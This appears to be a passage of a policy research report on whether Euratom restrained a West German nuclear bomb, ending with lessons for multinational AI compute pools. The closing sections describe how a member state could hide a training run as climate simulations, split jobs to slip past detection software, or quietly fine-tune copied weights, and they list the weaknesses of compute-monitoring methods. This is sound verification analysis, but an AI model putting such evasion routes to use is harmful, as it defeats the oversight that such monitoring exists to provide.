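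If Germany withdrew from the NPT, it would drop out of the 1973 agreement too. Euratom's inspectors could still visit its civilian plants, but the Euratom treaty does not ban a declared weapons programme. Article 3 of the Two Plus Four Treaty would then be the main legal obstacle. Germany could also leave Euratom, as Britain did in 2020, because the EU's withdrawal procedure has applied to Euratom since 2009. German law makes it a crime to build nuclear weapons, but parliament could change that by a simple majority.

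**German money for French weapons.** Article II of the NPT does not mention paying for another country's weapons, so a German contribution to the French budget would be lawful unless it bought Germany a weapon or the power to use one. The same reasoning applies to Article 3 of the Two Plus Four Treaty, in which Germany renounced the manufacture, possession and control of nuclear weapons.

The strongest legal objection to paying for additional French warheads comes from another part of the NPT. Jaeckel (2025), in *Deutschlands Griff nach der Atombombe*, points to Article VI and to a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice, under which all states must negotiate seriously about complete nuclear disarmament. Such payments would be hard to reconcile with that duty. But the duty does not prohibit spending, and a government could claim to be negotiating seriously while paying for the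 warheads.

Euratom regulates nuclear material, so it would not cover German payments in money. If Germany paid with enriched uranium or plutonium instead, the Supply Agency would have to handle the contract and the Commission would have to report the export to the IAEA. Uranium from Gronau would also be subject to the Treaty of Almelo, which bars Urenco from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

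**French weapons on German bases.** Germany already hosts American bombs that its own aircraft could drop if the American president released them. The research service reports that most lawyers consider this compatible with the NPT. French weapons under French guard, carried by French aircraft, would be easier to defend legally because no German crew would take charge of them. If German aircraft carried them, the legal dispute would be the same as the one over the American bombs.

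Article 5 of the Two Plus Four Treaty bars foreign troops, nuclear weapons and their carriers from the former East Germany and Berlin. This ban still binds France, Britain and the United States, according to *Völkerrechtliche Verpflichtungen aus dem Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages 2024). Nörvenich is in the west, so the Rafales could land there. It is less clear whether they could make a short visit to an eastern base, because an agreed minute lets the German government decide, reasonably and responsibly, what "deployed" means.

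Euratom's inspectors would have no right to see the warheads, because the defence exemption applies whether or not the weapons belong to the host state.

**A joint European force.** In the 1960s, Adenauer and his successor, Ludwig Erhard, supported a similar idea, a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several allies. According to Henke, West Germany instead got a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where members discuss nuclear policy. The Franco-German steering group offers Germany a comparable forum with France, which has never joined the NATO group.

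If Germany were one of several governments that could jointly order a launch, it would share control of the weapons, which Article II of the NPT and Article 3 of the Two Plus Four Treaty both rule out. France would also break its promise under the NPT not to transfer control to anyone. A German veto would be easier to justify, since a country that can only prevent a launch cannot use the weapons.

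A federal European state could avoid the problem under the NPT if it took over French defence policy and inherited France's nuclear status, as the Americans argued in 1967. But Article 3 of the Two Plus Four Treaty makes no exception for such a state, and Russia could object. The Euratom Treaty would not prevent the arrangement, because its defence exemption is not limited to national defence.

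## Did Euratom prevent a German bomb?

West Germany belonged to Euratom and never built a bomb, but that does not show that membership prevented one. Euratom could have done so in several ways, each of which would have left different evidence. It could have kept West Germany from getting bomb material, or caught anyone who diverted it. It could also have ruled out a separate deal with Washington, given German companies a reason to prefer civilian business, or made building a bomb more politically damaging.

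### What Euratom could have done

There is no known case in which the Supply Agency refused a German order, or the Commission obstructed a German plant, because of a possible military use. There should be such cases if Euratom had denied West Germany material. West Germany built its heavy-water reactors, its reprocessing plant and its test centrifuges. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), a study of how American alliances affected the spread of nuclear weapons, reports that in 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that West Germany's power stations would be able to make plutonium for 200 bombs a year within several years. Pressure from the United States did interrupt German work, when it got Adenauer to halt Degussa's centrifuge development in 1960.

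Deterrence by inspection is harder to observe, because officials seldom record a decision not to divert plutonium. Still, anyone planning a bomb should have seen the inspections as an obstacle. But when the armed forces' planning staff reviewed its options in 1961, it considered asking the WEU to lift the 1954 ban, which would have made little sense if Euratom had been the main obstacle.

Inspections can also work by reassuring other governments. British ministers cited Euratom's safeguards for this purpose in 1968, but the Americans had earlier wanted more reassurance. In May 1963 President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA and the US Atomic Energy Commission to look for signs of Franco-German nuclear cooperation. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* includes his declassified order. Euratom could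 not have told Bundy whether such cooperation existed, because a joint programme would probably have used French military plants. The State Department's intelligence staff found no evidence of a joint programme.

The American refusal to make a separate deal with West Germany had a clearer effect. In October 1955 an American envoy wrote that a firm position in Washington "might force Germans to give up lone wolf approach", as Segers reports. Under a separate deal, American inspectors would have tracked only American supplies, not any uranium that West Germany found for itself. By refusing the deal, the Americans pushed West Germany into a system that covered all its nuclear material.

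German companies did acquire a stake in the peaceful use of nuclear energy. By the late 1960s West Germany had one of the most advanced civilian nuclear industries in the world. But it owed this mainly to federal money and American technology, and its industrialists had fought Euratom. The industry gave West Germany something to lose from foreign sanctions, but it also brought the skills and plutonium that would make a bomb easier to build. In a 1960 draft letter to Adenauer, Heinz Krekeler came closest to arguing that a civilian industry could take the place of a bomb.

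A German bomb would plausibly also have angered West Germany's five partners and endangered the common market, which Bonn valued far more than Euratom, but German leaders rarely made this argument. When Egon Bahr, Willy Brandt's chief adviser, considered in mid-1968 what would happen if West Germany refused the NPT, he worried most about straining relations with the United States and mentioned isolation from the other allies second. Brandt feared that nobody would be ready to defend a country that stayed out of the treaty. In the passages Lanoszka quotes, neither man singled out Euratom.

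### American pressure and American troops

West Germany could not have held off a Soviet attack without American troops. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that this dependence gave Washington the means to stop a German bomb. In his theory, protection alone does not remove an ally's interest in nuclear weapons, because the ally can never be sure that the protection will last. The protector also has to threaten to leave if the ally builds a bomb and promise to stay if it does not.

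There is some evidence of such threats. In September 1962 Kennedy told the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, that if Germany began a nuclear weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and might even have to "haul out". This shows what Kennedy was prepared to consider, but since he was speaking to a British minister, it doesn't show that Bonn had heard the threat.

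In February 1968 Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, told Rainer Barzel, who led the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, that if West Germany refused to sign the NPT and defended itself with its own nuclear weapons, it would tear the alliance apart and might well be destroyed. Gerzhoy believes that West German leaders then came under unsustainable pressure to sign. Lanoszka disagrees. Barzel apparently left the threat out of his report to the chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, and Kiesinger never signed. Brandt signed in November 1969, when the Nixon administration was not pressing West Germany to sign. An American document from the time says the absence of pressure helped calm German opposition.

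Miller (2016), reviewing Gerzhoy's work in *Article Review 50*, finds the case for coercion convincing but asks why Bonn did not foresee the threats and avoid the subject altogether. He suggests that the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s. He may well be right, but then coercion is a poor explanation for the early years. According to the Wilson Center, Eisenhower had no objection to West German nuclear weapons, so fear of an American withdrawal over a bomb can hardly explain why West Germany had not started its own programme by 1960.

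Lanoszka puts more weight on the American troops themselves. In his view, the fear that they would leave prompted German interest in nuclear weapons, especially after reports of the Radford Plan in 1956. That autumn Adenauer wrote that American troops would be gone from Germany within four years at most. The fear had some basis, as *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes a failed American attempt in the first decade of the Cold War to pull the troops out of Western Europe and build up France and West Germany to take over.

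Lanoszka also doubts that Washington could use West Germany's dependence to make it obey. By 1963 American forces were spending about $675 million a year in West Germany, adding to the outflow of dollars and gold from the United States. Washington wanted Bonn to offset this by buying American weapons. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, linked the payments to the presence of the troops while insisting that he was making no threats. In the first year of a 1964 agreement, West Germany paid only $267 million of a promised $1.14 billion.

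The comparison is not quite fair to Gerzhoy. A German bomb would have alarmed every member of NATO as well as the Soviet Union, so a threat to leave over it would have been easier to believe than one over a late payment, which was only an annoyance. Lanoszka himself accepts that West Germany might have had a full weapons programme if NATO had not existed, and that the alliance limited how long Bonn could hold out against the NPT. Kiesinger complained that in the end one could do nothing against a superpower. German leaders understood how much they depended on Washington without an explicit threat.

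### A settlement between the superpowers

Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the German nuclear question as central to the Cold War. He argues that Europe became reasonably stable only once the great powers had resolved it, by about 1963. In the settlement he describes, the United States would keep troops in West Germany and ensure that it did not become a nuclear power, and the Soviet Union would tolerate the western presence in Berlin.

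Trachtenberg also argues that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began the Berlin crisis of November 1958 because he feared that Bonn would get nuclear weapons. If so, Euratom had not reassured him in its first ten months. There was little reason for it to do so, because West German forces were about to receive aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads, and Euratom did not inspect these weapons.

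Kennedy's remarks to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, support Trachtenberg's view of American aims. Kennedy said that Germany was his "particular concern" in the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the Multilateral Force, the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, was partly meant to make it harder for the Germans to press for weapons of their own. A German bomb would have wrecked an understanding that both superpowers wanted, and West Berlin would have been the obvious place for Moscow to retaliate.

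The theory explains the superpowers' motives better than it explains German decisions. Trachtenberg believes that the United States helped force Adenauer out of office in 1963, after he signed a treaty of friendship with de Gaulle. Lanoszka replies that the Christian Democrats had already agreed to his departure in 1961, as a condition of a coalition with the Free Democrats. In 1963 West Germany joined the ban on nuclear tests above ground, but it did not extend its 1954 promise. For six more years, the superpowers' settlement depended on West Germany not acquiring nuclear weapons, though no treaty committed it never to do so.

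### Opposition at home

On 4 April 1957 Adenauer told a press conference that tactical atomic weapons were nothing more than a further development of artillery. Eight days later eighteen nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg, replied with the Göttingen declaration. They pointed out that a single tactical weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They wrote that a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by expressly and voluntarily giving up atomic weapons of every kind. They refused to work on such weapons but wanted to continue working on peaceful nuclear energy.

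They had a receptive public. In 1955 a NATO exercise called Carte Blanche had simulated a nuclear war with more than five million West German casualties, and the published results caused an outcry. On 11 May 1957 Adenauer told his party's board that 67 percent of people polled opposed nuclear arms for the West German forces. He feared the issue would ruin his election campaign.

Public opinion could not stop a nuclear policy that the government and its allies both wanted. The Christian Democrats won an absolute majority in September 1957, and in 1958 parliament agreed to equip the armed forces with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads. The Americans kept custody of the warheads for German aircraft and missiles. A national bomb would have been much harder to push through, because it would have needed the kind of scientists who had just refused to help.

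Schwarz thinks Adenauer would probably have made West Germany a nuclear power if he could, but knew that trying would be political suicide at home. In Schwarz's account, an attempt would have provoked fierce reactions in the West and Moscow, which would have strengthened the opposition in West Germany. Adenauer would also have been defying the Western governments he relied on in a crisis, and Berlin was under threat for much of his time in office.

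This explanation is the most convincing because it includes the others. American protection gave Adenauer something to lose, the Soviet Union could have treated a German bomb as a cause for war, and many voters were already frightened. Geppert and Löttel question only its starting point, that Adenauer had a settled wish for a bomb. They find no firm proof of this and emphasise his distrust of his fellow Germans, whom he considered unsteady and easily led. That distrust gave him a reason of principle to keep such weapons out of German hands. Neither account treats Euratom as an obstacle. Schwarz mentions it chiefly as one of the negotiations that confronted Adenauer with West Germany's unequal position.

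### When German interest faded

If Euratom had changed what German leaders wanted, their interest in nuclear weapons should have fallen after 1958. De Gaulle ended the joint programme with France and Italy that year, but the Germans would have continued it.

Adenauer kept defending the option through Euratom's first years. In 1959 western officials considered making the 1954 promise part of an agreement with Moscow, which Adenauer angrily rejected. The following year General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, proposed giving the alliance its own medium-range nuclear missiles. Adenauer thought the plan excellent and wrote to Eisenhower several times urging him to adopt it. In January 1963 he told de Gaulle that Germany did not want atomic bombs unless developments in the world forced it to. Geppert and Löttel find that his reservations about the 1954 promise became most important during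 the Berlin crisis and his campaign against the NPT.

American officials still saw the same reluctance in April 1967, when they prepared papers for the trip to Adenauer's funeral. One of these, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), traces Bonn's objections to an unspoken unwillingness to give up access to atomic weapons for good while the Soviet Union still blocked reunification. On this reading, the option was valuable partly as something to trade.

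West German leaders were less interested in building a purely German bomb than in keeping the option to build one. In July 1962 the American embassy found no deliberate intention to start a programme, although it thought some leaders kept the possibility at the back of their minds. In February 1963 the defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, assured Kennedy that West Germany would not embark on nuclear "adventures", alone or with the French. An American intelligence estimate that June found no sign of plans for an independent force. De Gaulle's refusal, the Berlin crisis and the hope of a share in NATO's weapons can all explain the weak interest in a German bomb.

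The larger change came with the coalition of 1966, whose leaders, in Schwarz's view, had come to accept non-nuclear status as their own policy. Lanoszka dates the decisive step to 1969 and credits Brandt's *Ostpolitik*, his effort to improve relations with the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. The Soviet bloc wanted Germany to sign the NPT as a sign that he was serious. Both dates are closer to the NPT than to Euratom's founding, so Euratom probably did not reduce German leaders' interest in nuclear weapons. It could still have made pursuing them riskier.

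### Sweden, Italy and France

Three other countries help to separate Euratom's effect from the rest.

| Country | In Euratom | American ally | Weapons effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Yes | Yes | Joint plan with France and Italy | Ratified the NPT in 1975 |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Joint plan with France and West Germany | Ratified the NPT in 1975 |
| France | Yes | Yes | National programme | Tested a bomb in 1960 |
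| Sweden | No | No | National research from 1945 | Ratified the NPT in 1970 |

Sweden came much closer to a bomb than West Germany did. Its defence research institute began studying atomic weapons in 1945, and planners hoped to make plutonium from Swedish uranium in heavy-water reactors. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and at the end of the 1950s they put off a decision and officially limited the research to protection against nuclear attack. Sweden had no formal American guarantee and no Euratom inspectors, but cost, opposition within the governing party and the hope of an international treaty led the government to give up the option by 1968, when Sweden signed the NPT.

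A capable European state could therefore stop pursuing a bomb without Euratom. The comparison with Sweden has limits, because Sweden, unlike Germany, had not recently invaded its neighbours, and a Swedish bomb would not have upset the balance between the two blocs. West Germany faced more pressure to abstain, but it also had more reason to want a bomb, because the Soviet army was on its border.

Italy is closer to the German case, though less useful as a test. It lost its French partner on the same day as West Germany, relied on the same American protection and was interested in the Multilateral Force. The 1947 peace treaty barred it from atomic weapons, but the western powers released it from the military clauses in 1951. Italy therefore gave up the bomb without a promise still in force like West Germany's. Euratom may have contributed, but so may the alliance, and the Italian case gives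 no way to separate their effects.

France built a bomb against American wishes, even though Euratom and an American guarantee were both in place. Neither was enough to stop a government that had a programme under way, had its own uranium and had not promised to forgo nuclear weapons. Schwarz adds that France had the standing and the nerve to defy Washington, unlike West Germany, which could not hold West Berlin without its allies.

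### The 1954 promise without Euratom

If the six governments had failed to agree on Euratom in 1957, West Germany would still have been bound by its pledge in the Paris Agreements not to make a bomb on its own territory. But the WEU's arms agency could not have checked compliance, and American inspectors would have monitored only American fuel. If West Germany had found uranium that came without conditions, nobody abroad would have kept accounts of the plutonium in the Karlsruhe reactors.

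A government that wanted to cheat would have had more time before anyone noticed, though perhaps not much more in the early 1960s, when Euratom itself relied mainly on the operators' paperwork.

The gap might soon have closed. The Americans already worried about German nationalism, and companies wanted American enriched uranium. Washington could have demanded wide inspection rights in return for it, or asked the IAEA to take over. West Germany would then have been subject to foreign inspection, much as it was under the occupation, while France was not. That would have given Strauss and others a stronger grievance than Euratom did.

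Without Euratom, the NPT's opponents in Bonn would have lost a respectable excuse, but Brandt would also have had no compromise on inspection to help him with a divided parliament. West Germany might have signed under the same pressure but ratified even later.

West Germany's 1954 promise forbade it to build a bomb, and Euratom made it harder to build one in secret. If the governments had founded Euratom without that promise, West Germany would have had the same legal right as France to declare plutonium for defence. That would not have made a German bomb likely, because Adenauer would still have faced the same allies, voters and Soviet threats.

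### How much Euratom mattered

Euratom could have helped prevent a German bomb even if no bomb project was under way. Its inspectors worked in West Germany long before the IAEA began checking their findings, and a new chancellor could not lawfully have expelled them. The treaty also covered civilian plants in France, which made foreign supervision easier to accept for German politicians who had resented the occupation. No German plan to divert material is known, and Euratom may be partly responsible, since operators and officials knew that outsiders would see their records.

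Sceptics can reply that this last point would be equally true if the system had no effect. Adenauer had recommended Euratom to his cabinet as a route to the nuclear option, and three of the six members agreed to work on weapons together within eight months of signing the treaty. The promise of 1954, the need for American troops, the Soviet threat and German voters' fears all predated the first plant inspection. German leaders also repeatedly mentioned these factors when they discussed the bomb, but rarely mentioned Euratom.

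The sceptics have the better evidence that West Germany would not have built a bomb even without Euratom. Four other strong restraints already existed, and Sweden had fewer but did not build one. Euratom's defenders have the better case that it helped other countries trust German restraint. Without the inspectors, a large stock of German plutonium would have been much more alarming in the 1960s, whatever Bonn intended. Euratom lowered the risk that suspicion would grow into a crisis, but it did not end the suspicion, as the Kennedy administration's searches for a Franco-German programme show.

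### Did the French exemption weaken the restraint?

The defence exemption could have undermined Euratom by reminding the Germans that they were second-class members. Adenauer minded the difference. A few weeks after Suez, he told the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, that he was uneasy about a friend having nuclear weapons when he had none. Mollet answered that they must then have their own in five years, which pleased Adenauer. Later another French prime minister, Michel Debré, annoyed Adenauer by telling the National Assembly that states without nuclear weapons were satellites. Badalassi and Gloriant argue that the lack of a national deterrent, together with the division of Germany, deepened West Germans' sense of dependence.

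But this resentment was about the weapons, not Article 84. In 1962 the US State Department attributed Adenauer's talk of changed circumstances to both the British and French bombs, and Britain was not in Euratom. Schwarz finds that the British bomb irritated Adenauer more. Adenauer thought the French bomb was a reasonable response to doubts about American protection, and hoped that West Germany might one day benefit from it.

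A treaty without the exemption would not have stopped the French programme, because neither the French government nor parliament was willing to give it up. France would most likely have stayed out, leaving Belgian, Dutch and Italian officials to inspect West Germany while France admitted no inspectors. Few people in Bonn would have wanted that, and the French, who had pressed hardest for control of German industry, would have lost their role in that control.

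The exemption probably helped to bring in Adenauer as well, since a treaty that banned military use outright would have required him to make the wider promise he resisted until his death. But it also meant that West German opponents of later commitments could point to France, as they did over the NPT.

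## What the case suggests for pooling AI compute

Training a leading AI model takes months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few states can afford that alone, so several researchers and think tanks have proposed that groups of states pool their compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. If one member kept a military AI programme outside the pool, the arrangement would resemble Euratom, with its exemption for defence.

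Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further for a new purpose.

### Four plans for a shared project

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a plan for what they call bridge powers, countries with AI talent and some chips but too few to keep up alone. They put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so sharing the cost makes sense. Members could combine the data centres they have or plan, including five EU sites with more than 100,000 chips each. They would keep their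 national AI companies, which could build products on the shared models. Abecassis and colleagues expect the plan to strengthen members' armed forces but propose no separate rules for military work.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a pooled compute project led by the United States. Allied governments and companies would buy the next generation of chips together, train a model on them as a pilot, and expand with each new generation. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies, and the American government would probably make the decisions after consulting its allies. If the project went well, chip makers would sell their newest chips to it first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Belfield stresses that this would not ban private or national projects, which would get the chips a generation later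 and train smaller models.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it would cost €30 to 35 billion in its first three years, mostly for data centres. The founders would be EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive work. They would have to pay and meet criteria that might include democracy and the rule of law, but they could keep their national AI projects. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, none of the Commission's programmes follows the CERN model.

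Leicht (2026) proposes the largest plan in *The Moonshot*. He wrote it after the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, which cut off allied countries as a side effect. He estimates that a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia would have to spend about $500 billion over four years, more than half of it on some 3 million chips and their data centres. The project would buy out roughly half of the members' AI industry and take over government supercomputers. He doubts that governments will do this, and offers the plan partly to show what real independence would cost.

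Leicht's coalition would therefore absorb many national projects, and Belfield's would deprive them of new chips, while the other two plans would leave them alone. None of the four plans would require a member to promise not to train its own military models. A member could keep a military programme, as France did in Euratom, although it would struggle to equip one under Belfield's plan. The United States would hardly need a separate programme under that plan, because it would run the pool and have the greatest access to the results.

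None of these authors takes Euratom as a model. A legal study commissioned by the Centre for Future Generations compared Euratom with five other organisations, including CERN. It preferred a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can set up quickly to run research with companies. The Euratom Treaty also provides for Joint Undertakings, which mostly follow the rules for commercial companies (Article 49, *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016). This legal form suits a laboratory or a power station, but it does not include the powers that made Euratom unusual, such as inspecting every member's civilian plants.

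*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and it does not discuss Euratom either. The parallels below are therefore inferences from the history, not arguments from these sources.

### Buying chips through one agency

Euratom's supply monopoly mattered little once uranium became plentiful. A similar monopoly on chips would give a compute pool more power, as long as chips stayed scarce and few firms made them. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that exporting states control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. If those few chip companies agreed to sell only to the pool, it could enforce its monopoly without inspecting anybody, but it would lose that advantage if other manufacturers caught up. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level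 Governance of AI Compute*, warns that all control through hardware depends on this concentration, which may not last.

The pool would also need a rule for sharing chip time when members wanted more than it had. If it copied the Supply Agency's rule against favouring civilian uses, an army could book chips on the same terms as a hospital. The Supply Agency could have cited the 1954 renunciation to refuse a German order for bomb material, but a compute pool would have no such grounds unless its founders wrote them into its charter.

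### Owning the chips and owning the weights

A pool could legally own chips, as Euratom owned plutonium, but this would not stop a host government from sending police into a data centre on its own territory. Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they cannot take back if they leave. That works better for money than for buildings, which remain on the host's territory.

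Owning the weights would give the pool even less control, because they are so easy to copy. Belfield suggests that the project could give a copy to licensed companies or agencies in each country. He compares this to an enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to power stations under IAEA monitoring. But a power station has to account for the uranium it receives, and any it passed on would be missing, whereas a licensee could secretly pass on a copy of the weights and still have its own. Belfield accepts that someone would have to monitor licensees for copying, and for fine-tuning that gives a model dangerous abilities.

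The pool could instead keep the weights and let members use the model over a network. Petropoulos and colleagues would do this for the most dangerous models, license less dangerous ones and publish the rest. Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice to the founders, and advise against basing defence planning on AI systems whose owners can withdraw access. A defence ministry that took this advice would insist on its own copy, and the pool would then lose control of the weights that mattered most.

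### Declared jobs and a military cluster

A compute pool could require members to declare the purpose of every large job, as Euratom does for nuclear material. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists what such a system might certify:

- the number of operations used in training
- the type and size of the model
- whether the developer completed the required safety tests
- limits on where and for what people may use the model

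If a member declared a 30-day run and the logs showed 60 days, inspectors would have a discrepancy to investigate. As under Euratom, a member that openly declared a military job would break no rule unless the charter forbade such jobs.

A member with a military programme would probably want something like the treaty's defence exemption so that it could keep a cluster of chips closed to inspectors. Leicht mentions in passing that some countries would want secure data centres on their own soil for national security work. The treaty does not define when its exemption begins, and the starting point is even harder to define for AI. Military work could begin when the armed forces fine-tune a finished civilian model on secret data, or months earlier, when engineers train that model with military use in mind. If the founders left the question open, they could expect a dispute like the one over French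 plutonium plants.

A better clause would require the pool's staff to record how many chips left the pool for the exempt cluster, their serial numbers, the date, and whether a copy of the weights went with them. The staff would not learn what the cluster was doing, but the other members could work out the most it could compute with those chips. They would have to find out by other means about any chips the member had bought elsewhere.

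### American uranium and American chips

A compute pool would depend on the United States at least as much as Euratom did. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that, in practice, having enough computing power means having American chips.

Washington could support a pool by selling advanced chips only through it. It could also break one up by offering members separate deals, as Leicht expects it to. He imagines the Americans tempting Britain with data centres and an exemption from export controls, and he is not sure that Britain would refuse. In 1956, by contrast, Dulles refused West Germany a separate deal for its power industry.

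Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" to protect the coalition's supply of chips. If the United States stopped selling chips to the coalition, the coalition would withhold materials and machines that American chip companies need, including the advanced lithography machines made in the Netherlands. He calls this a highly risky bet.

The United States could also forbid military use of its chips and of the weights of models trained on them, as it did with Euratom's reactor fuel and the plutonium made from it. Enforcing the condition would be harder. A reactor regularly needs new fuel, which gives the supplier repeated chances to object, whereas a chip keeps working after the sale, for an average of four years according to Petropoulos and colleagues.

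### A hidden training run

Suppose a pool has 100,000 chips, and one member hosts a tenth of them. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for the H100, an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA. The member's 10,000 chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The time they need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations is

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

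The whole pool would need 29 days. In 2024 Belfield used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for runs larger than any so far. According to Ansari, the computation used in leading training runs has doubled about every six months. If that pace held for two years, the largest runs would be sixteen times as big, so the hidden run would produce a capable model but probably not one of the best.

Now suppose the member tells the pool that its chips are running climate simulations. If someone had taken 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, an inspector could still find the shortfall a year later. After 289 days of misuse, all 10,000 chips are still in their racks, and nobody can measure the lost chip time. The electricity bill isn't evidence of misuse either, because climate simulations also use a great deal of power. Inspectors can discover the misuse only if someone logged what the chips were doing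 at the time, in records that the host could not alter, and then checked the logs against the declaration.

Even honest logs would contain errors. The pool performs about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations a year, so if inspectors could account for these to within 1 percent, about 1.3 × 10²⁵ could go missing unnoticed. That is more than the 10²⁵ operations of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

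A member that had a copy of the pool's weights could avoid most of this trouble. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training, according to a study that Ansari cites. If the pool's model took 10²⁶ operations to train, 10,000 chips could adapt it for military use in less than three days. This would use less than 0.1 percent of the pool's yearly computation, far too little to show up in the accounts.

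### What inspectors can check in 2026

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to being used. The table shows those most relevant to a pool.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and billing records | Usable now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Software that recognises AI training from power, network and memory use | Usable now with cooperative hosts | No systematic tests against deliberate disguise |
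| Visits to data centres | Usable now | Labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Locating chips by timing their replies to a signal | Near term | Special equipment might fake the replies |
| Secure counters on chips | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Proof of training | Needs research | Methods still immature |
| Runs that start only when several governments approve them electronically | Speculative | No prototype |

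The recognition software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. It might well expose the false climate simulation, unless the host had shaped the job to resemble a real one. A host could also split the training into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each.

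A secure counter would record operations directly. The H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. A pool founded now would not have one until the early 2030s.

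For proof of training, the operator saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and records the training data used between them. An inspector repeats a few stretches of training and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. This can confirm that a declared run took place as described. To rule out an undeclared run, the inspector must also show that the declared runs account for all the chip time.

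Ansari doesn't think chips have to be tamper-proof. A government with a good laboratory can open and alter a few, but hardly thousands, so it may be enough if tampering leaves traces, as it does with the IAEA's seals. A pool of allies would also have an advantage over a treaty between rivals, because its own staff could run the machines and keep the logs, instead of relying on operators' reports as Euratom did at first.

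Logs measure only how much computation went into a model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that there is nothing equivalent to count or measure for AI capabilities. Inspectors know roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, but nobody can say with similar confidence what a government could do with a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

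### Where the comparison fails

Euratom can confiscate nuclear material. A pool could cut off a member's access to chips, but it could not take back model weights that the member had already copied. Petropoulos and colleagues would let members suspend or expel a country for passing on technology without permission. Euratom has no such power, and a pool may be better off without it too, since an expelled country would keep its copies of the weights and no longer have to admit inspectors.

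Civilian and military uses also overlap more in AI than in nuclear energy. Ordinary reactor fuel needs more processing before it can go into a bomb, and inspectors can watch for that. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair will find the same flaws for an attacker without modification. Petropoulos and colleagues recognise this problem in AI research on cybersecurity, and would assign sensitive work to in-house teams. But inspectors could read every log of a training run without learning which use a government intended. A defence exemption would be hard to apply to such a model, because military work on it might have no clear starting point.

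None of the plans includes a promise about military AI to match West Germany's 1954 renunciation, and one would be difficult to write. The 1954 protocol defined an atomic weapon in a short annex, but almost any capable model has some military use. Members might instead promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations outside the pool. Inspectors could check that at least roughly, but the limit would soon weaken. Ansari describes how better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, and how developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers. The member with the military programme would also have to accept the limit, and France never accepted one on its bomb.

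### The case against nuclear analogies

Hatz collects the reasons many critics doubt that nuclear history has much to teach about AI. They argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the leading work, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima left little doubt about the bomb. Much of this criticism is aimed at proposals for an "IAEA for AI", and some critics add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Supporters of such an agency disagree. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT, the IAEA and the treaty banning chemical weapons among the strongest precedents for binding AI rules backed by inspection.

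Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are not very alike. Nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, shows which policies failed, and reminds people that governments once seriously discussed radical ideas such as international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. These are good reasons to study the history, but weaker reasons to copy an institution.

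Some of the objections carry less weight when Euratom is compared with a compute pool. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity. Private industry was important in 1956 too, when German companies fought central control of their fuel. Other objections still hold, and Hatz reports that even researchers who favour control through chips accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a model's weights has no close nuclear parallel.

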